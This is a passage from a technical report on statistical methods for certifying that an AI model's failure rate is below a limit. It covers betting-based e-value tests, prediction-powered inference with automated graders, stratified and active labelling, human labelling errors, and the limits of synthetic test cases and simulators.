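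These error rates are for numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, so they don't show that grader-corrected bounds are safe for rare failures. The package won't correct a grader with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. That may be enough for comparing average scores, but 30 labels with no failures only establish that a model fails less than 9.5% of the time.

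### Betting against the claim that the model is unsafe

Some tests control the risk of wrongful certification at any sample size, without a normal approximation. One uses the running score described earlier, which starts at 1, and certifies the model if the score reaches 20. The score is an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and has an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis, that the model is unsafe, is true. An unsafe model therefore has at most a 5% chance of scoring 20 or above, because a higher chance would push the average above 1.

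An e-value works like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the claim that the model is unsafe. Before each human label h arrives, the gambler chooses a bet b. The label then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 − b(h − ε).

As with the earlier score, the average multiplier is at most 1 if the true failure rate r is at or above ε, so no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. The bet must stay below 1/(1 − ε) so that the wealth can't become negative.

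To bring in a grader, the tester pairs each human-labelled output with a fresh batch of outputs that only the grader checks, and replaces h with

q = h − λg + λ × (share of the batch that the grader flags).

The average of q is r for any weight λ, as in PPI++, so the gambler still can't profit from an unsafe model. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) uses this idea in a test called R-AutoEval+. The test divides the starting wealth among several weights from 0 to 1, and each share grows or shrinks separately. Weights that do well hold more of the wealth and so have more influence on later rounds.

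Suppose the limit is 12%, the bet is 0.5, and the grader flags one of the ten outputs in the batch. The wealth held by each weight is multiplied by:

| Human-labelled output | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Acceptable, grader passes it | 1.06 | 1.035 | 1.01 |
| Acceptable, grader flags it | 1.06 | 1.285 | 1.51 |
| Failure, grader flags it | 0.56 | 0.785 | 1.01 |
| Failure, grader passes it | 0.56 | 0.535 | 0.51 |

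If the three weights start with equal shares of the wealth and the first output is a failure that the grader flags, the total wealth falls from 1 to 0.785. The shares are then 43% for λ = 1, 33% for λ = 0.5, and 24% for λ = 0. A false alarm increases the wealth because it suggests that other flags are false alarms too.

### How many labels adaptive betting needs

Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ eventually does at least as well as the best of its weights, which include λ = 0 (human labels only) and λ = 1 (ordinary PPI). Let δ be the permitted chance of a wrongful certificate. As δ approaches zero, the average number of human labels needed to certify a safe model, divided by ln(1/δ), is at most

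1 / (growth rate of the best weight).

The growth rate is the average increase in log wealth per label under the best constant bet. The theorem assumes that the betting strategy's average shortfall per label against that bet becomes negligible as labels accumulate. It also assumes that extreme changes in log wealth are rare enough for a moment of slightly higher order than the variance to be finite.

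The guarantee is much weaker at δ = 5%. With ten weights, the best one starts with a tenth of the wealth, so its share alone would have to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold. That can take up to ln(200)/ln(20), or about 1.8, times as many labels. At δ = one in a million, the factor is less than 1.2.

Park and colleagues also give an approximation for the number of labels needed with a fixed weight:

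2 ln(1/δ) × [1 + Var(q)/(ε − r)²].

Their simulated example has a limit of 12%, a model that fails 10% of the time, and ten grader-only outputs per human label. At δ = 5%, the approximation gives about 1,350 human labels without the grader. With a grader that is right 90% of the time, it gives about 1,630 with λ = 1 and about 880 with the best weight. In their simulation, most of the wealth moved to weights near 0.5 with this grader, to about 0.9 when the grader was right 99% of the time, and to 0 when it was right 70% of the time.

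They then used the test to choose the smallest compressed version of a Llama model whose performance on trivia questions dropped by no more than 10%. With 100 to 300 human-labelled questions, R-AutoEval+ kept the loss within the limit. It chose smaller models than human labels alone or ordinary PPI when the grader was accurate, and matched human labels alone when the grader was poor. Choosing by raw averages, from either human or grader labels, led to models that exceeded the limit.

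In a second experiment with 200 human labels, R-AutoEval+ found shorter prompts than the other methods did. However, the team set the limit by checking which values let ordinary PPI approve at least one prompt, so the experiment is better evidence of efficiency than of the guarantee.

When failures are rare, the guarantee still holds, but the grader may save no labels. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, people find no failures, and the grader flags nothing. Without the grader, making the largest allowed bet brings the wealth to 20 after about 3,000 labels. With λ = 1, q can be as high as 2, so the largest allowed bet is half as large and the test needs about 6,000 labels. R-AutoEval+ with ten evenly spaced weights needs about 4,000, a third more than the test without the grader.

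### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, start from a stream of outputs and send each one to people with probability π. Write m(h) for the multiplier that a human label would give, and m(g) for the one based on the grader's verdict. If people don't label the output, the tester uses m(g). If they do, the tester uses

m(g) + [m(h) − m(g)]/π.

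This averages to m(h) over the random choice, so the result is still a valid e-value. The same substitution works in any procedure built from bounded multipliers of this kind, including procedures that detect when a failure rate changes. The tester can also retrain the grader on the labels collected so far, because each output's multiplier uses only a grader fixed before that output's label arrived.

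The corrected multiplier must never be negative, which requires

π ≥ 1 − (smallest possible m)/(largest possible m).

With pass/fail labels, this limits the bet to about π. If people label 1% of outputs, the bet can be at most about 0.01. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% would then take about 300,000 outputs for a model with no flags and no labelled failures. People would label about 3,000 of them, as many as in a test without a grader.

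The method works better for common outcomes. Csillag and colleagues used predictions from survey answers to estimate the share of people in a health dataset who had diabetes, and checked the true diabetes status of 1% of them. The resulting interval was narrower than one based on the checked cases alone. Treating the predictions as correct gave an interval that missed the true share.

In another experiment, they monitored a classifier of forest types, labelling 0.5% of its outputs while gradually corrupting the data. Their test raised an alarm much sooner than one that used only the labelled outputs. A test that treated predictions as correct raised the alarm even earlier, before the classifier had exceeded its error limit. Because the null hypothesis is that the classifier is safe, a high score is a warning but a low score doesn't certify safety.

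### Choosing a procedure

The number of labelled failures is a better guide to whether the guarantee holds than the number of labels. Suppose people find 10 failures in a large sample and compute the usual 95% upper bound with the normal approximation. A model whose true failure rate equals that bound would have an 11% chance of producing 10 or fewer failures, instead of the intended 5%. With 30 failures the corresponding chance is 8%, and with 100 it is 7%. PPI++ also needs enough failures that the automated grader missed, because these determine how far its estimate could be too low.

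A cautious rule of thumb is:

| Human labels | Failures that people find | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | None | Clopper–Pearson bound from human labels alone |
| Fewer than 30 | Any number | Clopper–Pearson bound from human labels alone |
| 30 or more | 1 to 99, or fewer than 10 that the grader missed | Clopper–Pearson, or R-AutoEval+ if failures are common |
| Several hundred or more | At least 100, including at least 10 that the grader missed | PPI++ |

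The tester should choose the procedure before labelling begins, based on the number of failures they expect from a pilot or an earlier model. Switching after seeing the results can raise the risk of error to as much as the sum of the two procedures' risks. A tester who can't predict the number of failures can plan to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a betting bound, each with a 2.5% risk of error, and use the lower one. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, this raises the minimum number of labels needed when none shows a failure from 2,995 to about 3,690.

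## Choosing which outputs people label

In the grader corrections described so far, people label a random sample of outputs. When failures are rare, they spend nearly all their time confirming that acceptable outputs are acceptable. The tester can instead use the grader's verdicts to choose which outputs people label.

### Separate bounds for flagged and unflagged outputs

The grader either flags a failure or misses it, so

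failure rate = rate of flagged failures + rate of missed failures.

The tester can bound each part and add the two bounds. Either bound could be too low, so the tester has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error between them.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, the total permitted error is 5%, and the grader flags 500 of a million outputs. People label all 500 and find 400 failures. At 99.5% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of flagged failures is 0.045%, which leaves about 0.055% for missed failures. People then label m unflagged outputs, drawn at random. If none is a failure, the remaining 4.5% error gives a bound of about 3.1/m on the rate of missed failures, so m has to be about 5,700. Splitting the 5% equally between the two bounds would raise m to about 6,600, because the flagged outputs already provide plenty of data and a larger share of the error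 would tighten their bound only slightly.

This plan takes about 6,200 labels, twice as many as the simplest test without a grader, but it is much more likely to pass a safe model that sometimes fails. If the grader catches 91% of failures, the true failure rate in this example is 0.044%. The simplest test, which requires 2,995 random outputs without a failure, would pass such a model only 27% of the time. A test that allows two failures in 6,294 random outputs would pass it 48% of the time. The divided plan passes it about 80% of the time, because the only failures that can appear in the unflagged sample are those the grader missed.

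### The failures that the grader misses

As explained earlier, a grader that might miss every failure saves no human labels, even if people label only the outputs it doesn't flag. If they label m of these and find no failures, the rate of missed failures is below about 3/m, so showing that it is below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 labels. With only 1,500 labels, a model with a missed-failure rate of 0.1% would pass 22% of the time.

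Labelling some unflagged outputs more often than others can't remove this requirement. Suppose people will label 3,000 of a million outputs, and the tester gives each output its own chance of being chosen. The average chance is 0.3%, so people will label, on average, at most three of the 1,000 outputs with the lowest chances. There is therefore at least about a 5% chance that they label none of them. If those 1,000 outputs are the failures, the test does no better than a random sample, and usually does worse.

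To do better, the tester has to assume that the grader tends to score failures higher than acceptable outputs. This assumption can hold for most failures but not for one kind, such as dangerous advice in a language the grader handles badly, and the tester could not detect the exception from the grader's scores.

Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search large archives for documents relevant to a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones to within two percentage points. If none of the 2,399 is relevant, the 95% upper bound is 0.125%, so a million unreviewed documents could include about 1,250 relevant ones. If the lawyers had already found 1,000 relevant documents, their true recall (the lawyers' term for sensitivity)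 could be as low as 44%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no relevant documents gives a misleading impression of perfect recall.

### Finding failures faster

Testers can reject an unsafe model with far fewer labels if people label outputs that the grader flags instead of a random sample. Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. The grader flags about 1.4% of outputs, and 31% of those are failures. If the model met a failure limit of 0.1%, at most 6.9% of the flagged outputs could be failures. If people label 20 flagged outputs and the tester rejects the model when at least four are failures, the tester will reject this model 91% of the time. The risk of rejecting a model that meets the limit is below 5%. A random sample would need about 1,370 labels to match those error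 rates.

A grader's scores can also make a count of failures more precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. The company samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then weights the results to correct for oversampling risky posts, as in importance sampling. For three policies, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

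Relying too heavily on the risk score widens the confidence interval. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score made the interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then had very large weights.

Testers can also use early results to decide which prompts to test further. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five replies from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. For 4,923 prompts, none of the five replies was a failure. When they sampled 150 new replies to each prompt, 16% of those 4,923 prompts produced at least one failure. A model trained on the first-round results ranked the prompts by risk, and the top 10% included 25%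 of the prompts that later failed. That is 2.5 times the share expected from random choice, but the other 75% ranked lower. The ranking helps a developer find failures to fix, but it doesn't bound how many remain.

### Sorting outputs into groups by score

Stratified sampling sorts outputs into groups, has people label a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs. If group k makes up a share w_k of outputs and has a failure rate p_k, the estimate has the smallest variance when the number of labels in each group is proportional to

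w_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)).

In the table near the start of the report, the grader flags 1,089 of 100,000 outputs, of which 90 are failures, and misses 10 failures among the rest. If people label the same share of each group, the effective sample size rises by 8%, the same as the ceiling for PPI++ with this grader. The best allocation puts 23% of the labels on flagged outputs and makes the effective sample size six times the number of labels. This can exceed the ceiling because the ceiling holds only when people label a random sample of all outputs.

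But the certificate does not improve sixfold. With 1,000 labels, about 770 go to unflagged outputs, and usually none of those is a failure. Even so, the rate of missed failures could be as high as about 0.4%. The variance is small because missed failures are rare in this example, but the tester can't know that from 770 labels.

Sorting outputs by the grader's score works well for common outcomes. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into ten groups and applies PPI++ within each, so that the grader can have more weight in groups where it is accurate. On a set of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings with this method gave about as narrow an interval as 600 without a grader. For a question-answering system, the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than with human labels alone, compared with 20%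 for PPI++ without groups. As with PPI++, the guarantee holds only in large samples.

Most of this benefit may come from the sorting alone. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the options on three sets of human preferences and on answers from 19 question-answering systems, with people labelling a quarter of each set. On the preference data, ignoring the grader's scores gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sorting the outputs into ten groups by score and averaging the human labels. After sorting, the best fixed linear correction would have lowered the error by only 1% to 5%.

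Giving some groups more labels was riskier. When Liu and colleagues allocated labels by the grader's uncertainty, the error ranged from 50% lower to 72% higher, depending on the system. In the worst case, the grader rated the answers in its top group as almost certain to be good, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Using a pilot study to adjust the allocation lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

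The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that this should mean precision and recall, and they propose using stratified sampling. Measuring recall requires estimating how many violations the platform missed, and labeling a plain random sample to do this is very expensive. Grouping posts by a classifier's score and sampling from each group reduces the cost, and a poor classifier makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

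### A labelling probability for each output

Active inference replaces the groups with a separate labelling probability π for every output. The tester averages the grader's verdicts g and, for each output that people label, adds a correction of

(h − g)/π,

where h is the human label. Dividing by π compensates for the outputs that people didn't label. If an output had a 5% chance of being labelled and turns out to be a failure that the grader missed, it counts as 20 failures.

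Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the probabilities that give the smallest error for a fixed budget. If every output has the same probability, the best value is

π = √[(c_g/c_h) × D/(Var(h) − D)],

where c_g and c_h are the costs of a grader label and a human label, and D is the average of (h − g)². For pass/fail verdicts, D is the share of outputs on which the grader and people disagree. In the earlier example with a 20% failure rate, D is 0.12 and Var(h) is 0.16. If a human label costs a thousand times as much as a grader label, people should label about 5.5% of outputs. But if D is about as large as Var(h) or larger, people should label everything. That is the case for a model that fails 0.1% of the time and a grader that disagrees with people on 1% of outputs.

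When π can vary between outputs, it should be proportional to the grader's typical error on each kind of output, capped at 1. If a grader gives a well-calibrated probability g that an output is a failure, the typical error is √(g(1 − g)). People should then label outputs scored 50% about 50 times as often as outputs scored 0.01%. If the 0.01% scores are too low, the failures the grader misses are among the outputs people are least likely to see.

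Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of five percentage points, active labelling needed about 40% of the usual budget. It needed about 50% on a subset with only the easiest and hardest cases to judge. The expensive labels came from repeated votes by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people, and the cheap grader was a small finetuned Gemma model. The tester also had data from other pairs of models for setting the probabilities. The gains were smaller when the tester first had to spend 200 labels on setting them.

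Pass/fail labels limit what active labelling can add. An accurate grader makes few errors, so active labelling has little variation in error to exploit. On question-answering data with human labels, varying π was only slightly better than keeping it constant. Liu and colleagues found that one active method beat uniform labelling for 18 of their 19 systems but beat simple sorting into groups for only four of them.

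### A trusted minimum sensitivity

None of these designs certifies a limit of 0.1% with fewer than about 3,000 human labels on unflagged outputs. An assumption about the grader can. If the grader catches at least a share s of all failures, then

failure rate ≤ (rate of flagged failures)/s.

In the first example, people labeled the 500 flagged outputs out of a million and found 400 failures. The 95% upper bound on the rate of flagged failures is 0.043%. If the sensitivity s is 80%, the overall failure rate is below 0.054%, and the tester can certify that it is below 0.1% with 500 human labels instead of about 6,200. The certificate is correct as long as s is at least 43%. Publishing that break-even figure would let readers judge the assumption about s.

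Assuming a minimum sensitivity for the grader helps more when flagged failures are rarer. If people checked every flagged output among a million and confirmed no failures, assuming a sensitivity of at least 50% would put the failure rate below six in a million. But if the tester assumes 80% and the grader catches only 40% of failures, the true failure rate can be twice the stated bound, and labelling more flagged outputs won't reveal the error.

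The tester therefore needs separate evidence for s. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their grader against 200 replies that one of them had scored without seeing its verdicts. Their published percentages imply that the grader caught 73 of 96 failures, or 76%, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 68%. To use this bound in a certificate, the tester would also have to allow for the chance that it is wrong, and the new model's failures would have to be as easy to catch as those 96. Planted failures, covered in the next section, are another source of evidence.

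Choosing a convenient set of outputs can undermine this check. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects outputs so that a grader agrees with other AI graders about as much on them as on the whole set. On average, this method needed about a third fewer human labels to estimate how well the grader's scores correlate with people's. It allows some bias in order to reduce the typical error, so its estimates are not a safe basis for a guaranteed minimum.

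### When the assumed error rates are wrong

Shen and colleagues' "boundedly bad judges" method limits both of the grader's error rates to a range. They tested it on Jigsaw comments classified by a small Qwen model and on SafeRLHF answers from Alpaca-7B, using Llama models as graders. The reductions in error described earlier come from these tests. Shen and colleagues also examined what happens when the limits are wrong.

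Their theory covers a simpler case, in which the tester fixes the two error rates at single values. If those values are wrong, the estimated failure rate is biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. Wrong values can still help in a small sample, where the reduction in random error outweighs the bias, but in a large enough sample they make the estimate worse.

When failures are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Shen and colleagues show that a small error in the sensitivity has r/(1 − r) times the effect of an equal error in the false-positive rate, where r is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an error in the false-positive rate has 999 times the effect of an equal error in the sensitivity.

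With millions of grader labels and few human ones, the method with fixed values gives nearly the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the model fails 0.1% of the time and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. A tester who assumes 80% sensitivity but has the right false-positive rate will estimate a failure rate of 0.113%, close to the true rate. If the tester instead has the right sensitivity but assumes a false-positive rate of 1.05%, the estimate will be 0.044%, less than half the true rate.

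Dividing by a minimum sensitivity avoids this problem because people check the flagged outputs and remove the false alarms. It also needs only a lower limit on one error rate. In practice, Shen and colleagues use ranges instead of fixed values, which should reduce the bias, but neither their theory nor their experiments provide a confidence guarantee.

### When people make mistakes

All of these bounds assume that human labels are correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of acceptable outputs as failures. Among 2,995 outputs from a perfect model, they will report about 15 failures on average, and the chance that they report none is about three in ten million. The model can't get a certificate for a limit of 0.1%, because its measured failure rate is five times the limit.

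Subtracting the 0.5% is rarely practical because the tester would have to know it very accurately. Measuring it to within 0.04 percentage points would take about 120,000 outputs the tester already knows are acceptable.

Having a second person review every output that the first calls a failure takes far fewer labels, about 15 extra here. But the second person must catch nearly all of the first person's false reports. If the second review upholds one in ten of them, a perfect model will still average 1.5 reported failures and will pass only 22% of the time. For a perfect model to pass nine times out of ten, the two reviews together may wrongly confirm at most one acceptable output in about 28,000 as a failure.

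The two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both people may misjudge a borderline output in the same way. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, where a language model labels the sampled posts, experts who check its false alarms typically find borderline content, not plainly harmless posts. The tester should therefore settle as many borderline cases as possible in the written definition of a failure before labelling starts.

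A second review can also dismiss real failures, which makes wrongly certifying a model more likely. If first reviewers recognise 90% of failures and second reviewers confirm 95% of those, the process counts only 85.5% of failures. Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% then requires about 3,500 outputs with no confirmed failures, instead of 2,995.

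## Generated test cases and planted failures

A tester can also have a machine write the test cases, such as prompts, conversations, pictures or simulated driving scenes. Generated cases are appealing when real ones are private or when a product has no users yet. They can reduce labeling if the generator supplies the right verdict with each case, for example by writing an arithmetic problem along with its answer. Otherwise someone still has to judge the model's output on every case.

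### Why generated cases cannot simply join the sample

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the stated distribution, Q(x) the probability that the generator writes it, and f(x) the model's failure rate on it. Then

real failure rate − failure rate on generated cases = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] f(x).

The number of generated cases doesn't appear in this formula. A million cases give a very precise estimate of how often the model fails on the generator's inputs, but they don't change the gap between that rate and the rate in real traffic. Importance sampling could correct for the gap if the tester knew P(x) and Q(x) for each case, but nobody knows how probable a given conversation is in real traffic.

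Suppose people have labelled 200 real outputs and found no failures. The tester wants to certify that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which requires 2,995 outputs without a failure, so the tester adds 2,795 generated cases. If the model fails on 0.5% of real inputs but never on the simpler generated ones, the combined sample will contain no failures 37% of the time, and the tester will certify a model that fails five times as often as the limit allows.

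Error rates measured on generated data can be far from the true rates. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, tested eight classifiers on generated records of bank customers. The measured error rates were 18% to 24%, while the true rates were 9% to 12%, even though the generator had learned from the same large dataset that defined the true rates.

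It's also hard to measure the gap from the generated data. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained generators on a small test set and used them to produce extra examples of small groups. This often gave better estimates for those groups than the real examples alone, because the generator could apply patterns from the rest of the data. To get an interval, they trained several generators and measured how much the estimates varied. But the generators all learn from the same test set, so if it contains no example of some failure, they can all miss it and still give similar estimates.

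### Moving real scores onto a synthetic scale

Some methods use generated examples and still keep a guarantee. One builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Each possible answer gets a score for how badly it fits. The tester computes the scores of the right answers in m labelled examples, ranks them from lowest to highest, and uses the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉ as a cut-off, where 1 − α is the target probability and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The set for a new example includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. With a 95% target and fewer than 19 examples, that rank is greater than m, so there is no cut-off and the set includes every possible answer.

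*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Maor Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses generated examples to get smaller prediction sets. Mixing the generated examples with real ones would break the coverage guarantee, so the method (SPI) maps each real example's score to a generated example's score.

The method replaces a candidate answer's score with a generated score and adds the answer to the set if the replacement is no higher than the cut-off for the generated scores. If the candidate's score would rank r-th lowest among the real scores, the replacement comes from a window of the ranked generated scores. The r-th lowest real score would fall within this window with probability at least 1 − β if real and generated scores had the same distribution. The replacement is the nearest generated score at or below the candidate's score, or the nearer end of the window if the candidate's score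 lies outside it.

The right answer to a new real example is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 possible ranks, and its replacement can't leave the window for its rank. So, however bad the generated data are, the set contains the right answer with probability at least

(number of ranks whose whole window lies at or below the cut-off) / (m + 1).

With 15 real examples, 1,000 generated ones, a 95% target and β = 0.4, this works out at 15/16, or 93.75%. Bashari and colleagues used these settings to classify photographs into 30 classes, with images generated by Stable Diffusion as the synthetic data. With only the 15 real photographs, conformal prediction had to list all 30 classes every time. SPI gave shorter lists and stayed within its guaranteed range. The guarantee also holds if the tester picks the generated examples that most resemble the real ones, as long as the tester decides in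 advance how many to pick.

### Three tests instead of one

Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, extend the idea to many other procedures, including the pass/fail tests behind certificates. Their method, GESPI, runs an ordinary test three times:

| Run | Data | Permitted error |
|---|---|---:|
| Base | Real only | α, such as 5% |
| Guardrail | Real only | α + γ, such as 7% |
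| Pooled | Real and generated | α |

The tester certifies the model if it passes the base run, or if it passes both the guardrail and pooled runs. A model that passes the base run is certified even if the generated cases are useless, so the method never certifies fewer models than the ordinary test. It also never certifies a model that fails the guardrail run. The chance of wrongly certifying a model is therefore at most α + γ, whatever generator is used.

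For a simpler version without the base run, the theorem gives a tighter bound:

chance of a wrongful certificate ≤ α + min(γ, d).

Here d is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how differently the pooled run would turn out if the real data also came from the generator's distribution. The error stays at 5% with a perfect generator, for which d is zero, but can rise to 7% with a bad one. The tester therefore accepts up to 40% more wrongful certificates for a chance to benefit from the generated data. Bashari and colleagues prove that some such relaxation of the error limit is unavoidable. They suggest setting γ to a fraction of α, such as a fifth or a half.

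Experiments with GESPI show why the guardrail matters. One repeated the photograph task with pictures from another generator, FLUX. The generated Siberian huskies looked convincing, but prediction sets based on them alone contained the right answer only 60% of the time, against a target of 95%. For magpies, where the generated pictures were more useful, GESPI's coverage was close to 95% and varied little between samples. With the guardrail alone, coverage sometimes dropped to 60% because it relied on so few real photographs.

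Another experiment used ten real proteins and 1,000 related sequences to decide which parts of a predicted protein structure to trust. For one protein, the method rejected the entire prediction when it used the real data alone. GESPI rejected 86% of it. About 7% of the protein was accepted but badly wrong, which was above the 5% target but below the 10% guardrail.

### What they add to a clean record

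If the real sample contains no failures, neither method saves many labels. GESPI can certify only a model that passes the guardrail. For a limit of 1%, a clean record passes at 7% error if

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.07,

which takes 265 real outputs instead of 299. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes 2,658 instead of 2,995. But a tester who accepts a 7% error needs only 265 or 2,658 clean outputs anyway, without generating anything. If the tester sets α to 3% and γ to 2%, so that the total is 5%, the minimum goes back up to 299 or 2,995. The generated cases can only block a certificate that the real data would have allowed. That is useful if they reveal a real weakness, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels.

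SPI has a similar limit. With m real examples, a set that leaves anything out can't have a guaranteed probability above m/(m + 1), so a guarantee of 99.9% takes at least 999 real examples. The guarantee is also weaker than a certificate, because its probability is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. The corresponding failure rate, 1/(m + 1), is the estimate described earlier, which holds as an upper bound with only about 63% confidence.

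Any method whose guarantee holds for every generator will have this problem, because one possible generator produces only cases that the model handles well. Those cases look the same whether or not the model is safe, so they carry no information, and by the earlier proof a certificate still needs about 3/ε clean outputs from real data. To do better, the tester has to assume something about how generated cases relate to real ones.

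### Learning the gap from earlier tasks

One such assumption is that the gap will be similar to past gaps. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, consider a tester who has no real data for the current task but has real and synthetic data for T earlier tasks. In safety testing, each task could be the evaluation of one model.

The tester computes a confidence interval for the current task from synthetic data alone, with error α₁. For each earlier task, the tester also computes an interval, with error α₂, for the gap between the real and synthetic results. The tester then ranks the lower ends of those gap intervals and picks the one at position (T + 1)α₃/2, rounded down, and ranks the upper ends and picks the one at position (T + 1)(1 − α₃/2), rounded up. Adding the two picks to the ends of the current interval gives the final one, which contains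 the true value with probability at least

1 − (α₁ + α₂ + α₃).

The proof requires the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the current task among the earlier ones would not change their joint distribution. The current task's gap is then equally likely to have any rank among all T + 1 gaps. A new model could easily break this condition, for example if its developer trained it on the generated cases from earlier evaluations. It may then do better on generated cases than on real ones by a wider margin than any earlier model did. Tan and Zrnic prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the tasks become less alike, but how much it weakens depends on distances between distributions that the tester can't observe.

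The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks. If a developer uses the method for many models, the bounds will be right for at least 95% of them, but they may be wrong much more often for unusual models.

Tan and Zrnic tested the method on a US election survey in which people rate social and political groups from 0 to 100, using answers simulated by GPT-3.5. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real contained the true average for only 3% of 33 questions from 2020. Intervals corrected for the gaps between simulated and real answers to 33 questions from 2016 contained it for 97%, but half of them were at least 30 points wide. Tan and Zrnic also estimated how often people preferred each of 73 chatbots to its rivals, using an automated judge's votes as the synthetic data. Intervals based on the judge's votes alone contained the true rate for 19% of the chatbots. The corrected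 intervals contained it for all of them, with a typical width of 6.7 percentage points.

Those widths are far too large for rare failures. To certify a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs evidence that the earlier gaps were below 0.1%. Suppose the tester needs only an upper bound and splits the 5% error into 0.1% for the current interval, 1.9% for the earlier gaps and 3% for the ranking. The method then requires at least 33 earlier models, with about 4,000 clean human labels for each. The new model needs no human labels, but the earlier models need about 130,000 in total. The method therefore makes sense only if the developer already has those labels from previous certificates.

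### A lower bound on the true error

Hoang Thanh and colleagues take another approach, which combines generated examples with a small real test set. They divide the inputs into regions, each centred on one real example, and compare the model's loss on the generated examples in a region with its loss on the real one. Leaving out terms for sampling error, their theorem says

true error ≥ error on generated examples − average difference in loss within regions.

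Their method then searches for the generated examples that make the right-hand side as large as possible.

The theorem assumes that the number of generated examples in each region follows the regions' real probabilities. These probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from the generator. In a simulation where the true error was 7.1%, the lower bound was 5.6% with a perfect generator and fell to 3.5% as the generator's distribution moved away from the real one. The tests on bank customers also used a generator trained on a large dataset, which a tester with little real data wouldn't have.

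A lower bound can't certify that a model is safe, and this one also can't reveal failures if the real sample contains none. If the model's loss is zero on every real example, the difference in loss within each region equals the loss on the generated examples, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero whatever the generator produces.

### Simulators and a few real trials

Robotics researchers often have a simulator and a small budget for real trials. If they run the same situations in simulation and in reality, they can use prediction-powered inference, treating the simulated results as grader verdicts and the real results as human labels.

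In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot arm that picks up objects. They paired 60 real trials with simulated ones and added hundreds or thousands of simulation-only trials. The method saved just over 25% of the real trials for one control program, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and just over 20% for another, with a correlation of 0.59. When they left out the hardest starting position, both the correlation and the saving disappeared. Further simulation stopped helping after a few thousand trials, because the 60 pairs limited how well the team could measure the simulator's errors. The random sampling that the guarantee requires held only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from online collections instead of the pool of 120 objects used in the real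 trials.

Savings can be much larger when the simulator starts from a recording of the real event. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed recorded drives in simulation and measured how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections. The simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 real recordings with 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real recordings. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and simulation hardly helped. Training a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance of the estimate still fell by only about 6%, partly because a quarter of the 200 real trials were used for training.

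These experiments measured average scores and distances, and Luo and colleagues note that averages may miss safety-critical problems. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, reports that grading partial progress instead of success or failure can save about 45% of real trials. That is more than the simulator saved for the robot arm, but rare failures usually have no partial scores to use.

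Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to choose the bets in a betting test like those described earlier. Only real results change the gambler's wealth, so the certificate is valid even if the simulators are inaccurate. The method's intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those from other methods, but only 10% narrower with ten or fewer real trials. If no trial fails, the method needs at least as many real trials as a direct test, however good the simulators are.

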